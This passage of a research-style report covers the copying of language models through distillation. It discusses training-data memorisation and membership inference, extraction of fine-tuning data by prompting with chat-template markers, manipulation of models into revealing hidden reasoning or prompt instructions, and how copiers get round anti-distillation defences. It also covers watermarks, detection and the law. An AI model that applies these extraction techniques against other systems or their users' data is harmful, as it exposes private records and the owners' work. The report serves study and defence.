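Memorisation can be much higher when the fine-tuning set is small. Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on 10,000 question-answer pairs from Dolly, the public collection that Mansurov and colleagues also used. The model reproduced 65% of a sample of its training answers exactly. Three smaller students, trained on the teacher's answers to the same questions, reproduced 13% to 32%, while models of the same sizes trained on the original answers reproduced 33% to 52%. Many answers in Dolly are probably short, which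 makes them easier to match exactly than 50 tokens of web text.

### Recognising a record

In both of those studies, the student trained on the teacher's own passages or questions, which an outside copier doesn't have. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, came closer to the copier's position. They split 11,000 Dolly pairs in half, trained the teacher on one half and used only the other half to train students, after checking that the halves didn't overlap. They then tried seven membership inference methods on the students to identify which records had been in the teacher's half.

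Tests of whether a record was in the training data are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen training record as more likely to be from the training data than a randomly chosen outside one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The highest scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on how the student had learned from the teacher. So a student can help reveal which records its teacher was trained on, even though the student never saw them.

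The traces are weak evidence about any one record. When Zhang and colleagues set the detection threshold to wrongly flag 5% of records outside the training data, the attacks on their largest GPT-2 students flagged, on average, only 7.35% of the real training records. Someone who thought a record was equally likely to have been in the data or not would be only about 60% sure it was there after a positive result, since 7.35 / (7.35 + 5) is about 0.6.

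The method that produced the 0.83 needs the teacher's probabilities. But sequence distillation, which needs only text, leaked the most at strict thresholds. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the teacher's answers contain sentences from its private half, which then become the student's training data. The teacher's owner can refuse to return probabilities, but a copier who builds a replica can read all of the replica's probabilities.

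The paper also reports that students memorised 11.35% of the samples that the teacher memorised. This figure doesn't show how many complete records came out, because it counts every record for which student and teacher reproduced the same number of tokens, out of a possible 32. A record from which each model reproduced three tokens would count as much as one that both reproduced in full.

The highest detection scores come from a different setting, on-policy distillation, which Lu, Patterson and colleagues studied in *Leaky Students* (2026). The student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher is also given a confidential reference answer that the student doesn't get. A hospital might do this with doctors' notes, so that a small model learns from the notes without direct access to them.

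To find out whether a given record had been part of this training, Lu and colleagues trained eight reference models without that record. They had the student write eight answers and looked for tokens to which the student gave a higher probability than any reference model did. In one maths experiment, only about 7% of tokens met this condition, which explains why methods that average over a whole answer missed the signal. Across 15 students, the new method had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best older method for each student. A version that used only the student's text had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.85.

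This attack requires an outsider to know the base model, the teacher and the training settings, and to have similar data for the reference models. It mainly threatens owners who distil their own models with private records, for instance to make a cheaper version. An outside copier has no confidential answers to show the teacher. But a rival help-desk company that used its own customers' conversations to train a replica of Apex could expose those customers in much the same way.

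### Why the figures disagree

| Study | What the student trained on | What counts as a leak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar and colleagues | The teacher's own passages, or the teacher's continuations of them | The next 50 tokens, exactly | 18 or 50 of 1,955 teacher-only passages |
| Singh | The teacher's answers to its own training questions | The training answer, exactly | 13% to 32% of answers |
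| Zhang and colleagues | Different questions from the same collection | Recognising a record | AUC of 0.64 to 0.83 |
| Lu and colleagues | Private questions, with a teacher that saw the private answers | Recognising a record | AUC of 0.875 on average |

A student model that can't reproduce a record may still assign it a slightly higher probability than it otherwise would, and a membership test adds up many such small differences. Memorisation and membership leaks are also strongest in different tasks. Zhang and colleagues found membership easiest to detect in creative writing and brainstorming, with an AUC close to 0.90. The AUC was below 0.60 for classification and for questions about a supplied passage, but those two tasks showed the most memorisation.

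Answering from a supplied passage is the task most like Apex's. Some of the apparent memorisation on this task may not be real, because a model can copy the right words from the passage without having memorised them.

None of the four studies tested a copier who had to write prompts without knowing what the private data contained. Even Zhang and colleagues trained their student models on questions from the same collection as the teacher's. A copier who writes customer messages from scratch would probably extract fewer records than any of these figures imply.

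In principle, a student can also learn records that its prompts miss. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained small networks on items with random labels, which a network can only memorise. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the items. In one experiment with three possible labels, students were right about half the time on items they had not seen, while models trained on the labels alone were right about 30% of the time. In other experiments, the students recovered every missing label.

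Suppose, as the simplest case, that the teacher has 1,600 weights and scores each item with a weighted sum of 1,600 inputs. Each exact score gives the student one equation with 1,600 unknowns. With 1,600 independent equations, the student can solve for every weight, and so has everything the teacher memorised.

Nobody could copy Apex's memory this way, because sampled text doesn't reveal exact scores and a language model has billions of weights. In the tests on structured data, the effect disappeared when the researchers made the teacher's probabilities nearly all-or-nothing. The effect is still a good reason for owners not to return full probabilities.

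### Rebuilding the fine-tuning set

If the teacher's answers contain its training examples, a copier could try to rebuild the fine-tuning set directly. Barbero, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) using OLMo 2, whose training data is published, so they could check the model's output against it.

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers, known as the chat template, show where each message starts and ends. These markers appeared only in the last stages of OLMo 2's training. When researchers gave the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, it wrote a user's question and then answered it. Many of these exchanges closely resembled examples from the fine-tuning set. The researchers collected a million samples from the version with 13 billion weights and compared them with the set's 939,000 examples.

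The number of training records counted as extracted depends on how a match is defined. One sample repeated the sum in a training question and gave the same worked solution, but listed different wrong options. String matching, which compares characters, put the two at 70% similarity, below the usual 90% threshold for memorisation. Comparing their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, gave a similarity of 0.99. The researchers estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data at least tenfold.

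Embeddings are the better measure of what the data is worth to a competitor, since a reworded maths problem teaches a model as much as the original does. They are worse for measuring privacy, because a conversation about a different woman who moved to a different street is not the first customer's record, however similar the meaning. A model may also write a standard question that resembles one of 939,000 examples without having memorised it. Even when the researchers left out the user marker, the samples had an average similarity of 0.857 to their closest training example, compared with 0.892 with it.

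Barbero and colleagues then used another model to clean up about 930,000 extracted examples and fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same version of OLMo 2 on the original data.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
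| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 59.5% | 59.2% |

The model trained on extracted data matched or beat the other model on six of the eight tests. It fell well short on following instructions, and the researchers suspect that too few of the extracted examples taught that skill. Their table leaves out the model's scores before fine-tuning, so readers can't calculate how much of the gain from fine-tuning was recovered.

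Models trained by reinforcement learning can also reveal their training data. Barbero and colleagues sampled 100,000 exchanges from a maths model trained this way, and found that it repeated some of its training questions word for word. This is surprising, because reinforcement learning doesn't directly reward reproducing the question. They then extracted 57,000 problems from a similar model they had trained themselves. A new model trained on these problems did about as well on four maths tests as the model they were extracted from. If a company uses its customers' messages as prompts for reinforcement learning, the model may memorise those too.

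The attack relied on control of the chat template, which anyone who runs an open model has. With a closed model like Apex, the provider adds the template's markers, and Barbero and colleagues leave open whether a similar attack could work there.

### Extraction from closed models

An outsider who sees only a model's text output can extract some of its training data just by asking. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on about 5,000 problems each, then asked them for questions on some 400 mathematics and coding topics. One untampered model reproduced 2.4% of its training problems almost word for word. Their main finding is that when strangers can contribute to a shared fine-tuning set, a few planted examples can make the finished model reveal several times as much of what other people contributed.

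*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* studies how an outsider who already has part of a training record might recover the rest. In a preliminary test, a fine-tuned model received 10,000 of its own training instructions. None of its answers exactly matched the training answers, though 152 were very close.

The main obstacle was an early wrong word, which leads the rest of the answer away from the training text. If the training answer begins "Thanks for telling us" and the model begins "Sorry", the model will probably never return to the original text. When the researchers corrected the model after each wrong token, it predicted 83% of the next tokens correctly. An untuned model would also guess many of these tokens, so the 83% doesn't measure how much the model memorised.

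The method uses the probability of each token to find where the fine-tuned model's answer might have gone differently. Wherever the chosen token had a probability below 80%, the method makes the model use its second choice and continue from there, producing up to ten alternative answers. A base model then writes alternatives from the same places. These show roughly what any model would say, so the differences reveal what fine-tuning added.

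Finally, the method picks two of the fine-tuned model's answers. It picks the one closest to the base model's, in case the fine-tuned model learned the example only weakly, and the one least like the rest, in case it learned the example thoroughly.

On average, the method's reconstructions scored 9.96% better in relative terms than those from plain questioning, and models retrained on its output did 9.41% better. When the outsider had the full instruction, similarity to the original maths answers rose from 0.390 to 0.445 on a scale of 0 to 1. With only a quarter of the instruction's words, it rose from 0.227 to 0.296. A different developer's base model worked almost as well as the actual one, so keeping the base model's name secret gives little protection here.

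The similarity scores also don't show that private facts came out. Maths and coding instructions largely determine their answers, so a model can get close to the original answer by solving the problem, but it can't work out a customer's new address that way.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) studies a case much closer to customer service, in which an outsider wants one user's personal details from a model fine-tuned on private conversations. It too assumes that the outsider can see token probabilities, so an owner who returns only text blocks both methods as published. But the text-only results of Lu and colleagues show that this doesn't stop membership inference.

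### What the answers reveal about the data as a whole

A model's answers can also reveal what kind of data it trained on, even if the answers contain no training records. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, fine-tuned one small model 36 times on 18 public datasets from five fields: medicine, code, maths, non-English text and fiction. Each version answered 200 neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine." A simple classifier then predicted each version's field from its answers, after training only on versions fine-tuned on other datasets.

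The classifier used only the text of the answers and picked the right field for 23 of the 36 versions (64%), compared with 20% for guessing. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 42% to 86%. The five fields are also easy to tell apart, and Rane expects finer distinctions to be harder.

The classifier could also tell which exact dataset a version had trained on, provided it had seen another version trained on the same one. It was right 98% of the time, even after Rane added versions trained on freshly drawn samples of each dataset. So the answers reveal something about the dataset as a whole that doesn't depend on particular examples. Apex's field is public, but a company might not want outsiders to know that its general assistant had trained on medical letters.

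### What owners can do for the people in the data

The most direct protection is to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training (de-identification), which Intercom says it does. A model can't reveal a phone number that it never saw. But a story can identify someone without naming them. In a small town, a message about a wedding dress that a courier left at the lighthouse may be enough to identify the person involved.

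Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, go further and replace each private text with an invented one. Their method masks personal details, writes several versions of the text that are more abstract, and picks one partly at random. A language model then writes variations on it, and the method discards any that are too close to the original or suspiciously predictable. In tests on medical abstracts and on Reddit posts about money troubles, membership inference against the results did no better than chance, while the texts stayed useful for training. However, the formal privacy guarantee covers only the choice between the abstract versions, not how they are produced from the private text.

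Removing repeated records (deduplication) helps because models memorise repeated text more readily, but it isn't enough by itself. The web passages that Borkar and colleagues used contained no duplicates, and the models still memorised some. The researchers had more success predicting which passages a student would memorise, based mainly on how well each text compresses. When they removed the 706 passages that the first student had memorised and trained a new one, it memorised only 4. The owner of a model could do this when distilling it, but this requires the original data and doesn't change what the teacher has memorised.

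Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that comes with a mathematical guarantee about the finished model. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one record, and let *M* be the training process, which involves some randomness. The process is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible finished models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that the owner chooses. The formula means that adding or removing any one record hardly changes which models training is likely to produce. In practice, the trainer limits how much each record can change the weights at every step and then adds random noise.

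The guarantee also covers any replica. A copier trains the replica on the finished model's answers and has no other access to the private records, so the replica is a function *f* of the finished model. The chance that *f*(*M*(*D*)) falls in a set *T* is the chance that *M*(*D*) falls in the set of models that *f* sends to *T*, and the inequality already applies to that set.

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. If a membership test wrongly flags 1% of outside records, then under the formula the test can catch at most e^ε × 1% + δ of the training records. With ε = 1, that is about 2.7%. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula doesn't rule out a test that catches every record.

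Lu and colleagues used an ε of about 8, and their own attack still dropped to chance. The table compares three ways they trained the same student, showing the student's improvement over its base in percentage points, followed by the attack's AUC.

| Training method | Maths | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | +5.00, AUC 0.92 | +3.98, AUC 0.97 | +0.57, AUC 0.85 |
| LoRA | +2.50, AUC 0.65 | +2.46, AUC 0.79 | +0.14, AUC 0.66 |
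| LoRA with differential privacy | +1.67, AUC 0.49 | +0.04, AUC 0.50 | +0.07, AUC 0.51 |

Differential privacy removed nearly all the benefit of training in medicine and code. In maths, the remaining gain was 1.67 points, which is only 4 more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts at each). An owner with millions of conversations would probably lose less of the benefit, because a pattern that many records share stands out more from the noise.

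The guarantee applies to each record separately, and one person may have many. A customer who contacted support 40 times has 40 records, and the protection for all of them together is much weaker than for one. A client firm with 100,000 conversations has practically none. Protection applied in training also doesn't cover the help articles and account details that a system like Fin fetches when a question arrives.

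All three remedies leave general patterns largely in place. De-identification removes the customer's name and street but not the way the model handles a parcel sent to an old address. Deduplication removes repeated copies, but the model still learns the same rule from thousands of different conversations. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, so a rule that doesn't depend on any single record can survive it, as can the overall character of the data, which Rane's classifier picked up. Even if an owner made sure that no customer's message ever came out of the model, a rival could still copy the rule about checking the address.

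## Preventing, detecting and suing over copies

In 2026, the owners of several large general models published accounts of copying they had caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. It accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

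That is only about 700 exchanges per account, and one busy programmer might send that many. Patterns across accounts revealed the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching requests at the same times. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

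In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies accused of copying, and GPT, Gemini and Grok to the models copied, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies write that DeepSeek copied a number of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not come out until August and September 2025. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

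OpenAI's two accounts are mostly about hidden reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer and the provider withholds. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes people manipulating OpenAI's models into reproducing this working where they could read it. On 24 and 25 July alone, the company counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later found similar prompts across a cluster of over 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

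OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. The company also tested its new safeguards with automated attackers. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the attackers' success rate at recovering the reasoning behind an earlier answer was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

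All these targets were general models, though the agencies list customer-service dialogue among the skills that Alibaba copied from Claude models and GPT-5. Google has warned that specialised models could be next. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini, then gives a hypothetical example in which a competitor could target a custom model tuned for financial analysis. According to Android Authority, John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told NBC News that cloning attempts could become more common as businesses train their own models on sensitive data. His example, also hypothetical, was a model trained on 100 years of secret trading strategies, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

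In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a specialised system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, in a federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that a Pathway founder had used another clinician's credentials to get access and had then tried to make the system reveal the hidden instructions in its prompt.

### Holding back what customers don't need

The easiest defence is to return only text, without probabilities. This blocks the methods that use probabilities to rebuild training records, as well as attacks that recover part of a model's weights. Honest users lose little. A support company might want the probabilities to help decide when a human should take over, but it can manage without them.

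Returning only text doesn't stop distillation, however, since students can learn about as much from text as from probabilities, as Mansurov and colleagues found.

Owners can also hide the model's reasoning, which may protect a specialised model more than hiding probabilities does. A copier who sees only the replies needs many examples to find a rule like the earlier one about exchanging unworn items, whereas a line of reasoning such as "unworn, so offer an exchange first" reveals it immediately. Customers who want a kind and correct reply don't need the reasoning, but a client firm that has to explain its decisions to a regulator might.

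OpenAI's own experiment gives only moderate support for hiding a model's exact reasoning. The company trained one student on a teacher's exact reasoning in programming and defensive security tasks, and another on what ordinary users see, including summaries of the reasoning. After the initial fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. OKDiario reports that after further training, it did better only when both students could use the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested, and the other student did better with less computing. So summaries may give a persistent copier much of what the full reasoning would.

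### Limiting who can ask, and how much

Providers already cap usage and check who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers abused most. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than their price would suggest. These measures also inconvenience legitimate users, a trade-off that Toner (2026) described to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April.

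The signs that exposed the 2026 campaigns would work less well for Apex. Anthropic looks for a large volume of similar requests on a few subjects, but an honest help-desk client also produces this pattern, because its customers often ask about late parcels.

Copying a narrow model also takes little traffic. Jahan and Sun trained their Meditron replica on 25,000 answers. Spread over a year, that is about 68 queries a day, fewer than a medium-sized shop would send, so a cap low enough to stop the copier would also cut off the shop.

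Query limits are more useful for protecting rare patterns. To find a pattern triggered by 1 prompt in 100,000, a copier needs about 300,000 different prompts, or over 800 a day for a year. A cap of 100 a day would prevent that, unless the copier already suspected the pattern and asked about it directly.

Direct access to Apex is expensive enough that there can't be many buyers, so Fin can ask each one what it is building more easily than a company with millions of users could. It can also check whether a buyer's traffic fits the buyer's business. A firm with 2,000 customers has no obvious reason to send 25,000 support questions, particularly if they cover shoes, mortgages and broadband.

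### Altering the answers

If customers must get answers, the owner can try to make those answers less useful for training. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of doing this. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. In each case, the student trained on 10,000 answers to maths, programming and general requests. The copier used a simple method, asking each question once and training on whatever came back.

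The table shows results without a defence and with four of the nine defences. Conversation scores run from 1 to 10. The last column is the average percentage by which each defence lowered the teacher's own scores, which measures how much it harms honest users.

| What the owner does | Student's maths | Student's code | Student's conversation | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
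| Rewords every answer as freely as possible | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Replaces 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Cuts answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Removes the working from answers | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Rewording the teacher's answers did not prevent copying, because the student can still learn from a correct answer in different words. It also damaged the teacher's code, because changing a word can break a program. Wrong answers barely affected the student's maths or programming, even when they made up 30% of the answers.

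Removing the working was the only measure that clearly hurt the student, and only in maths. It also reduced the teacher's maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%, although deleting the steps from a finished solution shouldn't change the final answer. The deletion may often have removed or garbled the answer too. In that case the student trained on bad answers, and 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the working.

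Another weakness of the comparison is that it leaves out the student's score before any training. Jiang divides the defended student's score by the undefended student's. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already a capable model. If it could do most of this maths and programming before training, the teacher's answers taught it little, and the defences had little learning to prevent.

#### Antidistillation sampling

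Antidistillation sampling changes how the teacher chooses each token. The owner keeps a small model as a stand-in for the copier's student and estimates, for every candidate token, how much worse the stand-in would get at the task if it trained on that token. The teacher is then made more likely to choose the harmful tokens, and a strength setting controls how much more likely. On school arithmetic, the original experiments reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%, but also reduced the teacher's by 20%.

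Those experiments also assumed a copier who sends each prompt once and trains on the raw text. Libon and colleagues repeated them with the same models and the same 5,231 prompts but a slightly more careful copier. Ordinary clean-up of the collected text, which needs no extra queries, lifted the student well above the published result. With at least two calls per prompt, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the five settings they tested. One extra input option, which some providers offer and Anthropic has removed from its recent models, raised the student's accuracy by about another 5 percentage points.

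A claim that a defence works means little without the number of calls, the number of different prompts and the interface it assumes. Libon and colleagues base a fair number of calls on what an honest user would need. If the defended teacher gives a correct answer with probability *q* on each attempt, a user who needs a correct answer will make 1/*q* attempts on average. At 70% accuracy that is about 1.4 calls per question, and more if some questions are much harder than others. A copier has no reason to make fewer calls than this user. A stronger setting makes both retry more, so it also increases the number of calls a copier can be expected to make. At the stronger settings, a copier making this many calls recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

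The retest used arithmetic, where the copier can check which answers are right. A copier of Apex would find that harder, because nobody outside Intercom has an answer key for when a model should offer an exchange. So altered answers might do more damage to a replica of Apex than to a student model trained on arithmetic, but shoppers who receive them can't check them either.

#### Rewriting the reasoning

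In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) change only the reasoning shown before the final answer. A second model rewrites this reasoning under an instruction designed to make it bad training material. To find a good instruction, the researchers had a language model propose candidates, tried each on stand-in student models, and fed the results back into the next round.

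The best rewriting instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, leaving it below 20% on both of the main maths tests. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. This gain came from using a model with 120 billion weights to rewrite the answers of a teacher with 7 billion. The owner of a top model has no stronger model to correct its answers, and would still have to pay for a second model to process every one.

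The defence still worked when the copier reworded the reasoning or gave more weight to its most informative steps. Ma and colleagues didn't report testing it against a copier that makes several calls per prompt, the method that defeated antidistillation sampling. A copier could also discard the reasoning and train on the answers, though in maths that would lose most of the material's value.

The method would do little for Apex, because a support reply has no visible reasoning and the reply itself is what the customer pays for. Jiang's results suggest that keeping such replies correct also keeps them useful for training. Apex's remaining options are to withhold what customers don't need and to know who its customers are.

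#### Altering answers only for suspects

As a compromise, the three agencies suggest subtly altering answers to accounts that the provider suspects of copying. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that can degrade a student model's performance. Libon and colleagues cite a March 2026 leak showing that Anthropic's coding assistant added invented tools to its hidden instructions.

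Altered answers meant for copiers can go mostly to honest customers. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 90% of copiers but wrongly flags 1% of honest users. Out of every 1,000 accounts, it will flag about 10 honest ones and, usually, the copier. Roughly nine in ten of the people receiving worse answers would be paying customers who had done nothing wrong and didn't know their answers had been altered. A support company could hardly justify this, since it would pass the altered answers on to its clients' customers. Suspending the account and asking questions is slower but does less harm.

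### Recognising a copy afterwards

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove it. The evidence can come from a mark planted in the teacher's answers or from unplanned resemblances between the copy and the teacher.

#### Planted marks

One common watermark uses a secret key. Before the model generates each token, a formula based on the key and the last few tokens splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but the key's owner can detect the watermark by counting green tokens. A student model trained on this text learns a weaker version of the same bias.

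To test a suspect, the owner gives it *n* different contexts and measures the average probability *g* that its next token is green. If green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary, a model that never saw the teacher's answers should average about γ. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, show that the probability of an innocent model scoring *g* or higher is at most

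p = exp( −2n(g − γ)² )

Suppose a watermark marks half the vocabulary green and a suspect model picks green tokens 55% of the time. With 200 contexts, the upper bound on the probability that a model without the watermark would score this high by chance is 0.37, which is too high to be evidence of copying. With 1,000 contexts, the bound falls to 0.007.

Plain watermarks need a strong lean before a student absorbs them, and this lowers the quality of the teacher's answers. Xu and colleagues therefore concentrate the lean where a student is most likely to learn it. Let *q* be the probability that a stand-in student gives to a token, and *L* the total probability it gives to all green tokens. Their method adds to the token's score an amount proportional to

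q × (1 − L) if the token is green, or −q × L if it is red

At the same accuracy on school arithmetic, this gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the plain watermark. Even 0.01 is weak evidence if the owner tests many suspect models, because about one in 100 innocent models would produce such a result by chance.

The formula also shows why a watermark suits some texts better than others. In the earlier example, the model gave "14" a probability of 70% for the returns period, "30" 20% and "7" 10%. If "30" and "7" are green, *L* is 0.3. The method adds 0.14 for "30" and 0.07 for "7", and subtracts 0.21 for "14", each multiplied by the strength setting. This makes the model more likely to give a wrong returns period. An owner could watermark the greetings and apologies in support replies, but would want to switch the watermark off for numbers, dates and names.

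Ma and colleagues plant a different kind of mark, an arbitrary pairing of a trigger and a target phrase, in 10% of the reasoning that the teacher shows. A model trained on that reasoning tends to give the target phrase when asked about the trigger. The researchers tested three students with 5 or 20 questions each and repeated every test 100 times.

| Student | Copies detected with 5 questions | With 20 questions | False alarms with 5 questions | With 20 questions |
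|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The trials also used fresh questions to the same few models, so they are weak evidence of how a wider range of models that are not copies would behave. An arbitrary phrase has one big advantage over a statistical lean, because a model that is not a copy is unlikely to produce it by chance.

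The mark has to appear in the text, though. Mansurov and colleagues found that a student doesn't pick up a hidden trigger from a few thousand ordinary answers that never show it. Ma and colleagues could put their mark in the reasoning, but Apex's would have to go in the replies, where shoppers would notice an odd phrase that appeared in one out of ten.

#### Resemblance without a mark

If nobody planted a mark, the owner can check whether the suspect finds the teacher's answers unusually probable. The difficulty is that any good model finds clear, conventional text probable. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get round this with an earlier version of the suspect:

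score = average per token of [ log p_suspect(text) − log p_earlier(text) ]

The score measures how much more probable the teacher's text became between the two versions. The researchers calculate it for several candidate teachers and pick the one with the highest score.

Of 24 students trained from four base models, three teachers and two sets of prompts, 19 improved on their base and were kept. The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19. Using probabilities without the earlier version identified the correct teacher 29% of the time when it was Llama-3.3-70B, and never when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B.

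Those candidates came from different developers, so their writing differed a good deal. Apex would be a harder case because another company may have fine-tuned the same open model for customer support without using Apex. A fair test would need to include that open model and other models built on it as candidates. The test would also need the suspect's token probabilities, which a rival selling a closed replica wouldn't hand over unless a court ordered it to.

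Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, aim for a stricter standard, a test of one suspect against one teacher with a known rate of false accusations. They train 50 comparison models on the teacher's reasoning for 500 questions and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. They then measure how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning and check which set the suspect resembles.

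A single question hardly separates the two sets, with an AUC of 0.67. If the scores follow bell curves, that is a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations. Adding up scores from independent questions multiplies the gap by the square root of the number of questions, so 500 questions would widen it to about 14 standard deviations. Real questions aren't fully independent, but in the experiment the totals for copies and innocent models still didn't overlap, and the test caught every copy.

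The p-value comes from counting. If *b* of the *M* innocent comparison models score at least as high as the suspect,

p = (1 + b) / (M + 1)

With 50 innocent models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. An owner who tested 50 innocent rivals at that level would accuse about one of them on average. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 innocent models, each with its own fine-tuning run.

Chen and Du's innocent models learned from reference answers, while a real innocent rival may have trained on reasoning from some other language model. Such reasoning could resemble the teacher's more than any reference answer does, and the experiment doesn't measure how often a model trained on it would be falsely accused. The test also assumes that the comparison models go through the same training as the suspect, and that the owner knows some of the questions the suspect trained on. Owners of general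 models may struggle to find those questions among billions of requests, but Fin could look up what one buyer had sent.

A support company can also look for simpler evidence, such as a shared mistake like the refunds on opened software in the earlier example.

### Contracts, trade secrets and copyright

#### Contract

An owner's most direct claim is breach of contract. Intercom could rely on its ban on developing competing models, and Anthropic's accusations in February also rested on its terms of service and regional restrictions. The owner has to show only that the buyer agreed to the terms and broke them, not that anything was secret. It could also negotiate with a few large customers for the right to inspect how they use the answers.

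A contract binds only those who agree to it, and someone who types questions into a shop's support window has probably agreed to nothing with Intercom. American courts have also disagreed about whether a contract can restrict copying that copyright law allows. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that forbade commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, even assuming that copyright didn't protect the listings. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims against a company that collected and sold public posts from X, partly because X was in effect claiming a private copyright over its users' writing. A rival who trained on Apex's answers would probably cite *X Corp.*, though a buyer who negotiated and signed a $250,000 contract is closer to the situation in *ProCD*.

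#### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has value because others don't know it, if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Act prohibits acquiring such information by "improper means", which include misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it, is not improper.

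*Compulife v. Newman* is the best answer to a copier who argues that questioning a model is reverse engineering. Compulife kept a database of life insurance premiums and let the public look up individual quotes on a website for free. Its rivals hired someone to run a program that collected more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that taking that much might be improper even though individual quotes were public, because a program can take far more than any person could by hand. It sent the case back to the lower court, which found for Compulife, and in 2024 the appeals court upheld that finding.

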